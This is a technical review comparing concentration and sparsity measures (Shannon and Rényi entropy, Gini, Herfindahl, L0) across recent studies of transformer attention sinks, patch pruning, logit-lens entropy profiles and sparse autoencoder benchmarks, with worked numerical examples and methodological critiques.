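Raw attention is the most concentrated of the three when the first token is included and the least concentrated when it is excluded. The same reversal occurs in both smaller LLaMA models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that value vectors concentrate the influence of the later tokens, but for entropy this holds only when the first token is excluded. The gap between 2.61 and 2.58 is small enough that another order might reverse it, while the gap between attention and contribution is larger.

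Leaving out the sink is reasonable when the aim is to find which tokens inform the output. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71 per cent of the attention but accounts for only 14 per cent of the contribution. Attention weights explain 8 per cent of the variance in contribution weights across first tokens, compared with 45 per cent for later tokens.

But the sink still affects the head's output. Its value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, so they partly cancel the combined contribution of many tokens with small attention weights. When the researchers shrank these vectors towards zero in the layers with sinks, the model's predictions got steadily worse. The researchers also found that a head's output is smallest when the sink's share of attention is well below 1, not when attention is most concentrated.

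Removing the first token may not be enough in models with several sinks, such as Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Cunningham and Muça Cirone, in their tests of token importance, counted a token as a sink if its vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's vector. A study that drops only the first position in such a model would still include sinks in its entropy figures. The safest practice is to report the sinks' total share of attention separately from the concentration of attention on the remaining tokens.

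### Three measures of attention to images

*LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures these two quantities separately in a model that answers questions about images. It measures how much of a head's attention goes to the image as a whole, then rescales the weights on image tokens to add up to one and measures their concentration. The model, also called LoopVL, passes its input through the same layers in two cycles of 64 layer calls each, so any change in a layer's attention between cycles must come from that layer's input.

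The researchers used three concentration measures on 32 examples:

- Shannon entropy divided by its maximum
- the Gini coefficient
- coverage, the smallest fraction of image tokens that together hold 80 per cent of the attention to the image

Mean entropy and mean coverage were lower at the final layer of the second cycle than at the final layer of the first, and the mean Gini coefficient was higher, so all three measures indicated sharper attention. The Gini coefficient also rose from 0.405 to 0.858 between the last call of the first cycle and the first call of the second, although these two calls use different layers.

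This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three measures respond strongly to how many tokens share the smaller weights. They also agree in the sink example, where the ten-token head needs 8 of 1,001 tokens to reach 80 per cent of the attention and the sink head needs 501. Only the Herfindahl index and the largest share rank the sink head as more concentrated.

A hypothetical case with 1,000 image tokens shows that the same could happen in LoopVL. In the first cycle, one token has 0.4 of the weight and the other 999 share the rest evenly. In the second, ten tokens share 0.6 of the weight evenly, another 320 share 0.4 evenly, and the remaining tokens have none.

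| Measure | First cycle | Second cycle | Sharper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy divided by ln n | 0.70 | 0.63 | second |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.86 | second |
| 80 per cent coverage | 67% | 17% | second |
| Effective number, order 2 | 6.2 | 27 | first |
| Largest share | 0.40 | 0.06 | first |

The Gini coefficients are close to the values on either side of the jump. Qian and colleagues caution that a high Gini coefficient does not identify sinks or the tokens that matter to the answer. The finding would be much more secure if the Herfindahl index or the largest share also rose in the second cycle.

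### Gini and entropy as guides to useful heads

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) directly test two measures in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*. Their method, GradSkip, maps the image regions behind a classifier's decision and gives more weight to heads with a high Gini coefficient. They chose the Gini coefficient over entropy because it already lies between 0 and 1, but dividing entropy by its maximum gives it the same range.

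The researchers scored each map by adding or removing pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracking the classifier's output. The rank correlation between a head's sharpness and this score was 0.387 when sharpness was measured by the Gini coefficient and 0.368 when measured by entropy. They then ranked the heads by each measure, divided them into quarters and compared the maps from each quarter with maps from all heads.

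| Heads used | Change in score, ranked by Gini | Change in score, ranked by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpest quarter | +0.264 | +0.252 |
| Second quarter | +0.057 | +0.044 |
| Third quarter | −0.025 | +0.026 |
| Most diffuse quarter | −0.091 | −0.038 |

The result for the third quarter changes sign, but the results in every cell have a spread of about 0.2, so the change means little. Either measure supports the conclusion that the sharpest heads give the best maps. As in LoopVL, the comparison omits measures that depend mainly on the largest weights.

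### Four versions of attention entropy

In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used attention entropy to sort the tokens that a language model generates during training on mathematics problems. Within each answer, they called the 20 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy "anchors" and the 20 per cent with the highest "explorers". Training on anchors alone was stable but levelled off early, while training on explorers alone collapsed in five of eight runs. Emphasising low-entropy tokens first and high-entropy ones later raised average accuracy on four test sets from 34.4 to as much as 37.4 per cent.

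The main experiments divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible positions. As a check, the researchers regrouped the tokens using three other versions of the measure: plain entropy, plain entropy for only the first 512 tokens of the answer, and the entropy of the 256 largest weights after rescaling. In all four versions, anchors needed fewer positions than explorers to accumulate a given share of attention. This is reassuring but expected, since the number of positions needed also measures concentration.

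When the researchers divided entropy by its maximum, anchors attended slightly further back in the text than explorers did, but with plain entropy, explorers attended much further back. The gap shrank when the researchers used only the first 512 tokens, and was small when they used only the 256 largest weights.

Li and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to position. More positions are visible late in an answer, so plain entropy can reach higher values and tokens can attend further back. For example, an early token that attends evenly to 20 of 200 positions has an entropy of 3.00, and a late one that attends evenly to 60 of 4,000 has 4.09. The late token is therefore more diffuse by plain entropy. Dividing each entropy by its maximum possible value gives 0.57 and 0.49, which makes the late token more concentrated. Economists draw the same distinction between absolute and relative concentration.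 The researchers sensibly drop any claim about distance and interpret attention entropy only as a measure of concentration.

All four versions are Shannon entropy, so the check varies the scale and the list of positions but keeps the order at 1. None of them removes the first token, so it is unclear how many anchors have low entropy because of a sink. A row with 0.8 of its attention on the first token and the rest spread evenly over 1,000 others has an entropy of 1.88, lower than the 2.30 of a row spread evenly over ten tokens. The first row would count as more of an anchor, although it draws on no particular part of the text.

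Anchors reached every threshold the researchers used, up to 90 per cent of attention, in fewer positions, which counts against this as the main explanation. The row with the sink reaches 90 per cent after 501 positions, compared with nine for the ten-token row. Anchors with strong sinks must therefore also have fairly narrow attention elsewhere, unless the sink receives nearly all the attention.

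### Could a sink reverse the Integral Transformer comparison?

In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of attention, measuring concentration by entropy alone. They were concerned that standard attention puts too much weight on tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation and the marker that opens a text. Two earlier designs, Cog Attention and the Differential Transformer, counter this by allowing negative weights. Cog Attention gives each weight the sign of its score, and the Differential Transformer subtracts one set of softmax weights from another. The Integral Transformer instead averages several sets of scores before applying softmax, so its weights stay positive.

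In models with 125 million parameters, standard attention had the lowest entropy, Cog Attention and the Differential Transformer had the highest, and the Integral Transformer was in between at most layers. The Integral Transformer also had the best average accuracy on eight benchmarks, with 41.2 per cent compared with 39.8 for standard attention, 40.3 for Cog Attention and 40.5 for the Differential Transformer. Kobyzev and colleagues suggest that its intermediate concentration improves accuracy. This explanation, unlike the accuracies themselves, depends on how concentration is measured.

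An attention sink on the first token could reverse the ranking of standard and differential attention by concentration. In an invented example with 200 positions, the standard row puts 0.7 of its attention on the first token and the differential row puts 0.05 there. Each row spreads the rest evenly, the standard row over 100 other tokens and the differential row over 12.

| Measure | Standard row | Differential row | More concentrated |
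|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1.99 | 2.56 | standard |
| Effective number, order 2 | 2.0 | 12.9 | standard |
| Gini coefficient | 0.84 | 0.94 | differential |
| Entropy without the first token | 4.61 | 2.48 | differential |

Entropy and the Herfindahl index both give the published ranking, the Herfindahl index more strongly. Using the Gini coefficient or removing the first token reverses it. The shares in this example are invented, but real models show the same contrast in their sinks. In the larger models, with 1.2 billion parameters, standard attention gave more weight to special tokens and punctuation than to any other category, while the Differential Transformer moved much of that weight to words and numbers. Lower entropy in standard attention may therefore reflect a large sink and be a poor measure of how selectively the heads treat the rest of the text.

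Negative weights raise a separate problem, because entropy is calculated from shares, which cannot be negative. Kobyzev and colleagues subtracted the smallest weight in the row from every weight and then divided by the total. When the smallest weight is negative, this raises every zero weight above zero. Suppose a row of 100 tokens has −0.05 on the first, 0.8 on another and zero on the remaining 98. After the subtraction, those 98 tokens have 0.05 each and together hold 85 per cent of the total, so the effective number of order 1 is 76. Taking absolute values instead, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did for contribution weights, gives an effective number of 1.25.

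Such rows are probably common, since on average half of the heads in Cog Attention and 41 per cent of those in the Differential Transformer gave the first token a negative weight. The subtraction could account for some or all of these two designs' high entropy. Standard attention and the Integral Transformer have no negative weights, so this problem doesn't affect how they rank against each other, but the sink still does.

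### Averaging over queries and heads

Two heads can rank in opposite orders by mean entropy and by mean Herfindahl index even if every row has only two tokens, as with the two-class classifiers described earlier. This can happen when one head mixes very sharp rows with very diffuse ones and the other has only rows of intermediate sharpness, without any sink or long tail.

The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the measurement, and studies differ on this.

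| Study and measure | Order of steps |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and Muça Cirone, entropy | measure each row, then average over queries, heads and layers |
| Santiago Toledo and Martínez, entropy | measure each row, then average over queries |
| Kobyzev and colleagues, entropy | measure one row per head, for the last token, then average over heads |
| Qian and colleagues, entropy and coverage | measure each row, then average over queries and heads |
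| Qian and colleagues, Gini | average the rows of each head, then measure |
| Buratti and colleagues, Gini | put all rows of a head into one list, then measure |
| Li and colleagues, entropy | average the heads of one layer, then measure each row |

If each of 64 image patches in a head attends only to itself, every row has an entropy of zero, the sharpest possible value. The Gini coefficient of all 4,096 weights in one list is 0.98, which is also very sharp. But if the rows are averaged first, every patch has a weight of 1/64 and the Gini coefficient is 0. The Gini coefficient in LoopVL could therefore rise between cycles without any row becoming sharper, if different queries came to attend to the same parts of the image. Entropy, which the researchers measured row by row, fell, so the rows did become sharper on average.

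Averaging over heads has a similar effect. If two heads each put all their weight on one token, and the tokens differ, each head has an effective number of 1, but their average has an effective number of 2. Some of the explorers that Li and colleagues found may be tokens for which each head attends sharply to a different token. Measuring each head separately would classify those explorers as concentrated.

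## Two transformer studies that varied the order of entropy

Two other studies varied the order of the entropy they used and kept the rest of the method fixed, which none of the attention studies above did. One uses entropy to choose which parts of an image a network can discard. The other uses it to describe how a language model's prediction develops from layer to layer.

### Dropping image patches

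A vision transformer's tokens are image patches. The computation its attention requires grows with the square of the number of patches, so dropping uninformative ones partway through the network reduces it. In *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning*, Aizawa and Igaue (2026) drop the patches whose attention is most spread out. They had noticed that in DeiT-S, a small classifier trained on ImageNet photos, attention entropy tends to be high for background patches and low for patches on the object.

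The network has 12 blocks, each with one attention layer, and pruning takes place in blocks 4, 7 and 10. The steps in each of these blocks are:

1. For each patch, take the weights with which it attends to all the patches. Leave out the class token, which gathers information for the final answer.
2. Compute the Rényi entropy of these weights in every head and average it over the heads.
3. Keep a fixed fraction of the patches, those with the lowest average, and pass only these and the class token to the next block.

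This fraction, the keep rate, applies three times, so a keep rate of 0.5 leaves an eighth of the patches for the last two blocks. Aizawa and Igaue fine-tune the network for 100 passes through the target dataset with pruning on, so each combination of order and keep rate needs its own training run.

The order of entropy can change which patches are kept. Suppose patch A gives 0.4 of its attention to one patch and spreads the rest evenly over 150 others, while patch B attends evenly to 20. At order 1, the effective numbers are 40 for A and 20 for B, so B has priority. At order 2, they are 6 and 20, so A has priority.

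Aizawa and Igaue tested entropy orders 1, 2, 5 and 10 at seven keep rates. They compared the results with EViT, from *Not All Patches are What You Need* (Liang, Ge and colleagues, 2022). EViT keeps the patches that receive the most attention from the class token and does not use entropy.

### Small differences on ImageNet-100

On ImageNet-100, a general image dataset with 100 classes, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 86.74 per cent without pruning. At a keep rate of 0.7, its accuracy was 86.14 per cent at order 1, 85.60 at order 2, 86.30 at order 5 and 86.72 at order 10. The gap of 1.12 points between orders 2 and 10 is the largest at any keep rate. At the same keep rate, DeiT-B, a larger version of the network, was more accurate at order 2 (86.44 per cent) than at order 10 (86.16).

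Aizawa and Igaue compared EViT with whichever order scored best at each keep rate. Measured this way, entropy pruning of DeiT-S beats EViT by 0.36 points on average, but any single order used at every keep rate beats it by only 0.05 to 0.21 points. The best of four noisy results will usually beat a single result even when the methods are equally good. Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Comparison*, warn of a similar problem, in which one researcher reports the average of ten training runs and another the best of ten.

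Replacing entropy with another measure makes no more difference than changing its order. An earlier paper by Igaue and Aizawa (2025), *Patch Pruning Strategy Based on Robust Statistical Measures of Attention Weight Diversity*, ranked patches by how much the class token's attention to them varies between heads. That method reached 85.90 per cent with about as much computation as a keep rate of 0.6, at which the four orders of entropy range from 85.50 to 85.78 per cent.

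The later paper's comparison of computing requirements probably overstates accuracy at a keep rate of 0.5. It lists 86.68 per cent, almost the same as without pruning, but the highest value for that keep rate in the main results is 85.68 per cent, which fits the results at neighbouring keep rates.

### Large differences on FGVC Aircraft

The differences are much larger on FGVC Aircraft, where the network must tell 100 aircraft variants apart. The table gives the accuracy of DeiT-S in per cent, with averages calculated from the published figures. Without pruning, accuracy is 79.72%.

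| Keep rate | EViT | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 5 | Order 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 71.29 | 77.53 | 71.56 | 78.94 | 79.84 |
| 0.8 | 72.10 | 77.71 | 67.54 | 76.75 | 74.32 |
| 0.7 | 78.88 | 72.91 | 77.11 | 80.14 | 78.55 |
| 0.6 | 76.30 | 76.06 | 71.50 | 77.77 | 78.70 |
| 0.5 | 78.82 | 68.44 | 73.87 | 78.16 | 80.29 |
| 0.4 | 73.69 | 74.68 | 80.02 | 80.29 | 77.38 |
| 0.3 | 76.96 | 64.45 | 70.15 | 74.26 | 77.08 |
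| Average | 75.4 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

At a keep rate of 0.5, accuracy rises from 68.44 per cent at order 1 to 80.29 per cent at order 10. Aizawa and Igaue argue that higher orders suit this dataset because telling similar aircraft apart requires sharply focused attention on small parts. They conclude that researchers should tune the order for each keep rate.

The test set has 3,333 images, so a single accuracy near 75 per cent has a sampling error of only about 0.75 points, far too small to explain a gap of 12 points. But variation between training runs could explain it, and Aizawa and Igaue report one accuracy per combination, with no repeated seeds.

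The results point to such variation, because accuracy sometimes rises as the network discards more patches. At order 2, accuracy is 67.54 per cent with a keep rate of 0.8, which leaves half of the patches at the end, and 80.02 per cent with a keep rate of 0.4, which leaves about 6 per cent. EViT's accuracy also rises, from 71.29 per cent at a keep rate of 0.9 to 78.88 per cent at 0.7, and the order cannot be the cause because EViT has no order parameter.

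Orders 5 and 10 also give very different results in places, although they should keep much the same patches because both entropies depend mostly on the largest weight in a row. If that weight is m, the Rényi entropy lies between −ln m and 1.25 times that value at order 5, and between −ln m and 1.11 times that value at order 10. With a keep rate of 0.9, which removes only a tenth of the patches at a time, DeiT-B scores 84.04 per cent on Aircraft at order 5 and 71.44 at order 10. With a keep rate of 0.3, DeiT-S scores 84.00 at order 5 and 67.26 at order 10 on Oxford Flowers102, a dataset of flower species.

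The best order on Aircraft differs between DeiT-S and DeiT-B at all seven keep rates. At a keep rate of 0.7, order 1 is the worst of the four for DeiT-S, with 72.91 per cent, and the best for DeiT-B, with 83.32 per cent. An order tuned on one network would be of little use for the other.

Other experiments suggest how large an effect the order of entropy could plausibly have. Kriuk and Sobhy (2026), in *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?*, trained another small vision transformer on Aircraft with two seeds per configuration, and the standard deviation never exceeded about half a point. Their network processes a coarse image, then processes selected regions in detail. Selecting those regions at random instead of by attention lowered accuracy by 2.45 points. Random selection does less harm in this network than in pruning, because the network still processes the other regions coarsely. Even so,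 a gap of 12 points between two orders of entropy would be nearly five times as large.

Kriuk and Sobhy's results also suggest that training was unusually unstable in the pruning experiments. One possible cause is the learning rate. Igaue and Aizawa used an initial rate of 0.001 in their 2025 paper, which has nearly the same set-up and the same unpruned accuracy on ImageNet-100. That is ten times the rate Kriuk and Sobhy used for the main part of their network, and a high rate can destabilise fine-tuning on a few thousand images.

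Some evidence still suggests that order has an effect. At a keep rate of 0.5, DeiT-B repeats the pattern of DeiT-S on Aircraft, with 66.85 per cent at order 1, 71.92 at order 2, 83.29 at order 5 and 82.09 at order 10. But the pattern disappears at 0.6, where order 1 is the best of the four with 82.24. The two networks, three datasets and seven keep rates give 42 settings in which to compare each higher order with order 1. Order 2 scores higher than order 1 in 26 of them, order 5 in 28 and order 10 in 27, where equally good methods would do so in about 21. All three counts use the same 42 runs at order 1, so a few unlucky runs there would make order 1 look worse in all three.

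Repeating the training would show whether the difference between two orders exceeds the variation between runs. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, five runs per order would give a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference, which is small enough to confirm a gap of 12 points but not one of 3.

### Attention received instead of attention given

In *Rényi Entropy*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) score a patch by the attention it receives from the other tokens. They recommend orders 2 to 4 because the main object stands out more clearly in heat maps at these orders, but they don't report how accuracy compares across orders.

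Su and colleagues' score depends on the total attention a patch receives as well as how concentrated it is, because the weights need not add up to one and they do not rescale them. Suppose one patch receives 0.01 from each of 196 patches and another receives 0.1 from a single patch. The sums of squares are 0.0196 and 0.01, so order 2 favours the first patch, even though its attention is spread evenly. The sums of fourth powers are about 0.000002 and 0.0001, so order 4 favours the second. Changing the order therefore changes how much the total counts as well as how much the peaks count.

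Su and colleagues also tested random pruning in the same three blocks as Aizawa and Igaue. After fine-tuning on ImageNet at a keep rate of 0.7, accuracy was 79.4 per cent with random pruning, 81.0 with the class token's attention and 81.1 with their own score. Ignoring the attention weights reduced accuracy by less than 2 points, so changing the order of entropy is unlikely to reduce it much more on a general dataset.

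### The entropy of intermediate predictions

*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) applies entropy to a model's predictions instead of its attention. A language model ends by converting its internal activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion after any earlier block to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Ali and colleagues compute the entropy of the prediction after each block, from first to last, to get the entropy profile of one generated token. They then join the profiles of successive tokens into a longer one.

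They then test what the profiles can predict by giving each one the most common label among its nearest neighbours. This method distinguishes families of models, such as Gemma and Llama, and kinds of task, such as continuing a story or counting its words. It also predicts, less reliably, whether a model has answered a multiple-choice question correctly.

Ali and colleagues varied the order of entropy in a test of output format. They asked two models to write a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log on each of 150 topics, and classified the profiles by format. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. The ranges are standard deviations over ten splits of the data.

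| Order | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.3 ± 1.6 | 97.8 ± 1.6 |
| 1 | 98.7 ± 1.1 | 97.8 ± 2.4 |
| 5 | 98.4 ± 1.7 | 96.6 ± 2.6 |

The largest difference between orders is 1.4 points, about the size of the variation between splits, so it means little that order 1 ranks first for Gemma and ties for first for Llama. The finding that the format can be identified from the profiles therefore holds at all three orders. However, the task is so easy that even a poor choice of order might score well. Predicting whether an answer is correct would be a more sensitive test, since its AUC is only 67 to 74, but Ali and colleagues used only Shannon entropy for it.

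Ali and colleagues explored a wider range of orders by computing the cosine similarity between the profiles of different texts. Below order 0.2 and above order 20, the similarities are almost uniform, so the profiles hardly differ between texts. The similarities vary more between about 0.5 and 20, which they consider the informative range.

The lower limit arises because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so at order 0 the effective number is the vocabulary size at every block and for every text. For high orders, Ali and colleagues suggest that the entropy falls into a narrow range because it depends on a handful of top tokens. This is only part of the explanation, because even the entropy of infinite order can vary widely. It equals −ln m, where m is now the largest probability, so it is 0.1 when m is 0.9 and 4.6 when m is 0.01.

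The profiles could still be useful for classification despite their uniform similarities. For example, the profiles (11.5, 11.4, 11.0) and (11.5, 11.0, 11.4) have a cosine similarity of 0.9996, but a classifier that measures the distance between them could tell them apart. The classification results cover only orders from 0.5 to 5, so the evidence for stability is weaker between 5 and 20.

### Selecting items and describing profiles

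The choice of order affects a whole profile less than it affects a selection of patches. The classifier only requires texts of the same format to have similar profiles, and they can remain similar even if a change of order alters every value. Differences at a few blocks also matter less when the profile includes many others. In a separate test on kinds of task, AUC was 90.5 with all blocks of a Gemma model but only 68.3 to 78.8 with a single block. Pruning, by contrast, compares patches with one another and discards those beyond a cut-off, so any reversal in their ranking across the cut-off changes which patches the network processes.

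In one experiment, Ali and colleagues also use entropy to choose which blocks to skip while a model answers multiple-choice questions. They call a rise in entropy from one block to the next "expansion", because the model is considering more candidate tokens, and a fall "pruning". In the Llama models, skipping the single block with the greatest expansion reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In most of the Gemma models, skipping expansion blocks did more harm than skipping pruning blocks, but in one it did less.

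This experiment used only Shannon entropy, and the same block could get a different label at another order. Suppose a model gives ten tokens a probability of 0.1 each before a block. After the block, one token has a probability of 0.5 and 1,000 other tokens share the rest evenly. Shannon entropy rises from 2.30 to 4.15, which counts as expansion. The entropy of order 2 falls from 2.30 to 1.39, which counts as pruning. Recomputing the changes at order 2 from the same intermediate predictions would show whether the block essential to the Llama models still has the greatest expansion.

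## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Attention weights and predicted probabilities come directly from a language model. Interpretability researchers also measure concentration in sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks they train on the model's internal activations. A language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a much larger set, and researchers hope that each feature matches one concept. For the token "Canada", the active features might stand for "country", "North America" and "starts with C".

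Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic design. From an activation vector x, the network computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The first line is the encoder. It gives every feature a score, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, so h lists how strongly each feature is active. The second line is the decoder. It rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b to minimise

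‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the activations (the sum of their magnitudes) multiplied by a coefficient λ. Raising λ makes h sparser and the reconstruction worse.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

Researchers use the word "sparse" for three different lists of numbers.

| What is sparse | The list | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| The code for one input | activations of all features on that input | L0, averaged over inputs |
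| One feature's activity | that feature's activations on all inputs | firing frequency, the fraction of inputs on which it is active |
| One feature's effect on the output | that feature's score for every token in the vocabulary | none is standard; entropy after a softmax is one choice |

The mean L0 equals the sum of all the features' firing frequencies. With 16,384 features and a mean L0 of 32, the average feature fires on 0.2 per cent of inputs. The same average is possible whether firing is spread evenly across the features or concentrated in a few. If the same 32 features fired on every input and the others never did, every input would have a sparse code, but knowing which features fired would not help distinguish one input from another.

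Real autoencoders have milder versions of this problem, including features that fire too often to be interpretable and "dead" features that never fire. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore counts dead features separately from L0. The benchmark uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which each fire between 0.05 and about 40 per cent of the time. On average, 34 are active at once.

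The third kind of sparsity is independent of the other two. A feature that fires on one input in ten thousand may raise the probability of a single token or slightly shift the probabilities of thousands of tokens.

### Why training uses substitutes for L0

Papers report L0 because it has a plain meaning, the number of features a person would have to examine to account for one activation vector. Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, reducing an activation from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the count unchanged. The same reduction lowers the L1 norm by 0.1. Minimising the L1 norm therefore pushes every active feature towards zero, and the weaker ones reach it.

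L1 would be a poor measure of sparsity to report. The lists (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same L1 norm, but the first has an L0 of 1 and the second has an L0 of 4. Shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder directions to match also lowers the L1 norm without changing the reconstruction. The basic design prevents this by fixing the length of those directions.

Newer designs control L0 more directly. TopK keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest across a batch of b inputs, so L0 averages k but can vary between inputs. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold below which its activation becomes zero, and a coefficient in the training loss sets the overall sparsity.

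### Dictionary size and unequal activations

The set of features is often called the dictionary. The table compares three cases. In the first, the dictionary has 16,384 features, and 32 of them are equally active on an input. In the second, the dictionary has 65,536 features, but still only 32 are equally active. In the third, one feature has 69 per cent of the total activation and 31 others have 1 per cent each.

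| Measure | 32 equal, out of 16,384 | 32 equal, out of 65,536 | 32 unequal, out of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Effective number, order 1 | 32 | 32 | 5.4 |
| Effective number, order 2 | 32 | 32 | 2.1 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.963 | 0.982 | 0.996 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.9980 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 |

Widening the dictionary raises the Hoyer measure and the Gini coefficient, just as adding dead units to a layer does, even though a person would still have 32 active features to examine. The wider dictionary could have 128 equally active features and the same Gini coefficient, 0.9980, as the narrow one with 32. L0 and effective numbers are safer for comparing autoencoders of different widths.

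L0 cannot distinguish the first case from the third, but entropy can. This matters most for TopK autoencoders, which fix L0 in advance, so L0 cannot be used to compare inputs. The Gini coefficient and the Hoyer measure also detect the difference at a fixed width, but they rank the second and third cases differently. The wide dictionary with equal activations is sparser by the Gini coefficient, while the narrow one with unequal activations is sparser by the Hoyer measure.

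Ignoring the width can also be misleading. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every input perfectly by reserving a feature for each one, yet explain nothing. No concentration measure would detect this problem, because a list with one non-zero entry is as concentrated as possible.

Description length increases with the autoencoder's width. Specifying which 32 features are active takes about 330 bits when there are 16,384 to choose from and 394 bits when there are 65,536. Some researchers have used description length to choose a width and an L0 together, but the method requires all the candidate autoencoders to reconstruct their inputs about equally well.

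### Does a better trade-off mean better features?

Most papers on new designs plot reconstruction against L0 and prefer whichever design reconstructs best at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well this predicts other qualities. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with L0 from 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight metrics. Their main results concern Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. One of their measures of reconstruction is the loss recovered,

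(H* − H₀)/(H_orig − H₀)

where H_orig is the model's usual error in predicting the next token, H* is its error when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best trade-off and a design called Matryoshka came fifth of seven. Matryoshka trains the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, then successively larger parts, which encourages general concepts to come first. Despite its mediocre reconstruction, it scored best on five of the eight metrics in the L0 range from 40 to 200:

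- sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few features can classify texts by a known attribute
- feature absorption, which checks for failures such as a "starts with S" feature that skips certain words because more specific features have taken them over
- RAVEL, which tests whether editing features can change one fact about a city and leave others alone
- spurious correlation removal (SCR), which deletes features to remove an unwanted association, such as between profession and gender, from a classifier
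- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether deleting the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class

Two of these five results, those from SCR and TPP, are now weak evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark he had helped to build and recommended against using either score. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

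The number of features deleted, N, plays much the same role in SCR as k does in a top-k share, and changing it can reverse the result. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* and compared their SCR scores with how closely their features matched the true ones. The rank correlation was 0.65 for N = 10, −0.31 for N = 50, −0.15 for N = 100 and −0.64 for N = 500. Karvonen and colleagues had concentrated on N = 20, which lies between N = 10, where better autoencoders tended to score higher, and N = 50, where they tended to score lower. Even at N = 10, a perfect autoencoder that Chanin had built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

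Sparse probing was more reliable, particularly a version with 113 datasets instead of five. But no metric was good at distinguishing between similar autoencoders. When Chanin compared four very different autoencoders, the metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. For four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder, the average was 0.08, so the choice of metric largely determined which variant came first.

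Matryoshka autoencoders lead on sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL, which is still evidence against judging quality by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Artificial data give more direct evidence because the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders matched those features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which select features one at a time, reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly.

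However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a different ranking on the same data. With 100 active features (k = 100), TopK explained the most variance (95 per cent) and matched the true features most closely (0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1), while Matryoshka was the worst of four designs on both measures (84 per cent and 0.38). Ranking the designs by variance explained and by feature match gave the same order at k = 20 and differed only by a near-tie at k = 100, so better reconstruction went with better features. But explaining most of the variance did not guarantee a close match, since BatchTopK explained 89 per cent and scored only 0.49. The two studies used different settings and different formulas for the match, and it remains unsettled which design recovers features best.

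Karvonen and colleagues measured sparsity only by L0, so their results do not show whether another measure would change how designs rank on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, though it could. Suppose one autoencoder has 64 active features, one with 68.5 per cent of the total activation and the others with 0.5 per cent each, while another autoencoder has 20 equally active features. The second is sparser by L0, but the first is sparser by the effective number of order 1, which is 6.9 for the first and 20 for the second. A design that leaves many weak activations would therefore look better if researchers plotted reconstruction against the effective number. They could compute this number from the stored activations without any new training.

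### Choosing L0 wrongly

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 can be too low even when reconstruction is good, which a plot of reconstruction against L0 doesn't show. They generated activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained autoencoders with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. The one with an L0 of 18 learned many of them correctly but mixed others together, and every feature learned with an L0 of 5 was a mixture.

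This mixing can lower reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. For example, suppose that two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1. They appear together on half of all inputs, and each appears alone on a tenth. The autoencoder has two features but can activate only one at a time. If its features match the concepts, it misses one concept whenever both are present, and its mean squared error is 0.5. If the second feature instead points halfway between the two concepts, the autoencoder reconstructs the joint cases perfectly. It then makes errors only on inputs with the second concept alone, and its mean squared error is 0.05.

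Every concentration measure gives these two dictionaries the same score, because each dictionary activates one feature at a time. The dictionaries differ in the angle between their features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose checking the average cosine similarity between decoder directions, which was lowest at the correct L0 in their artificial data.

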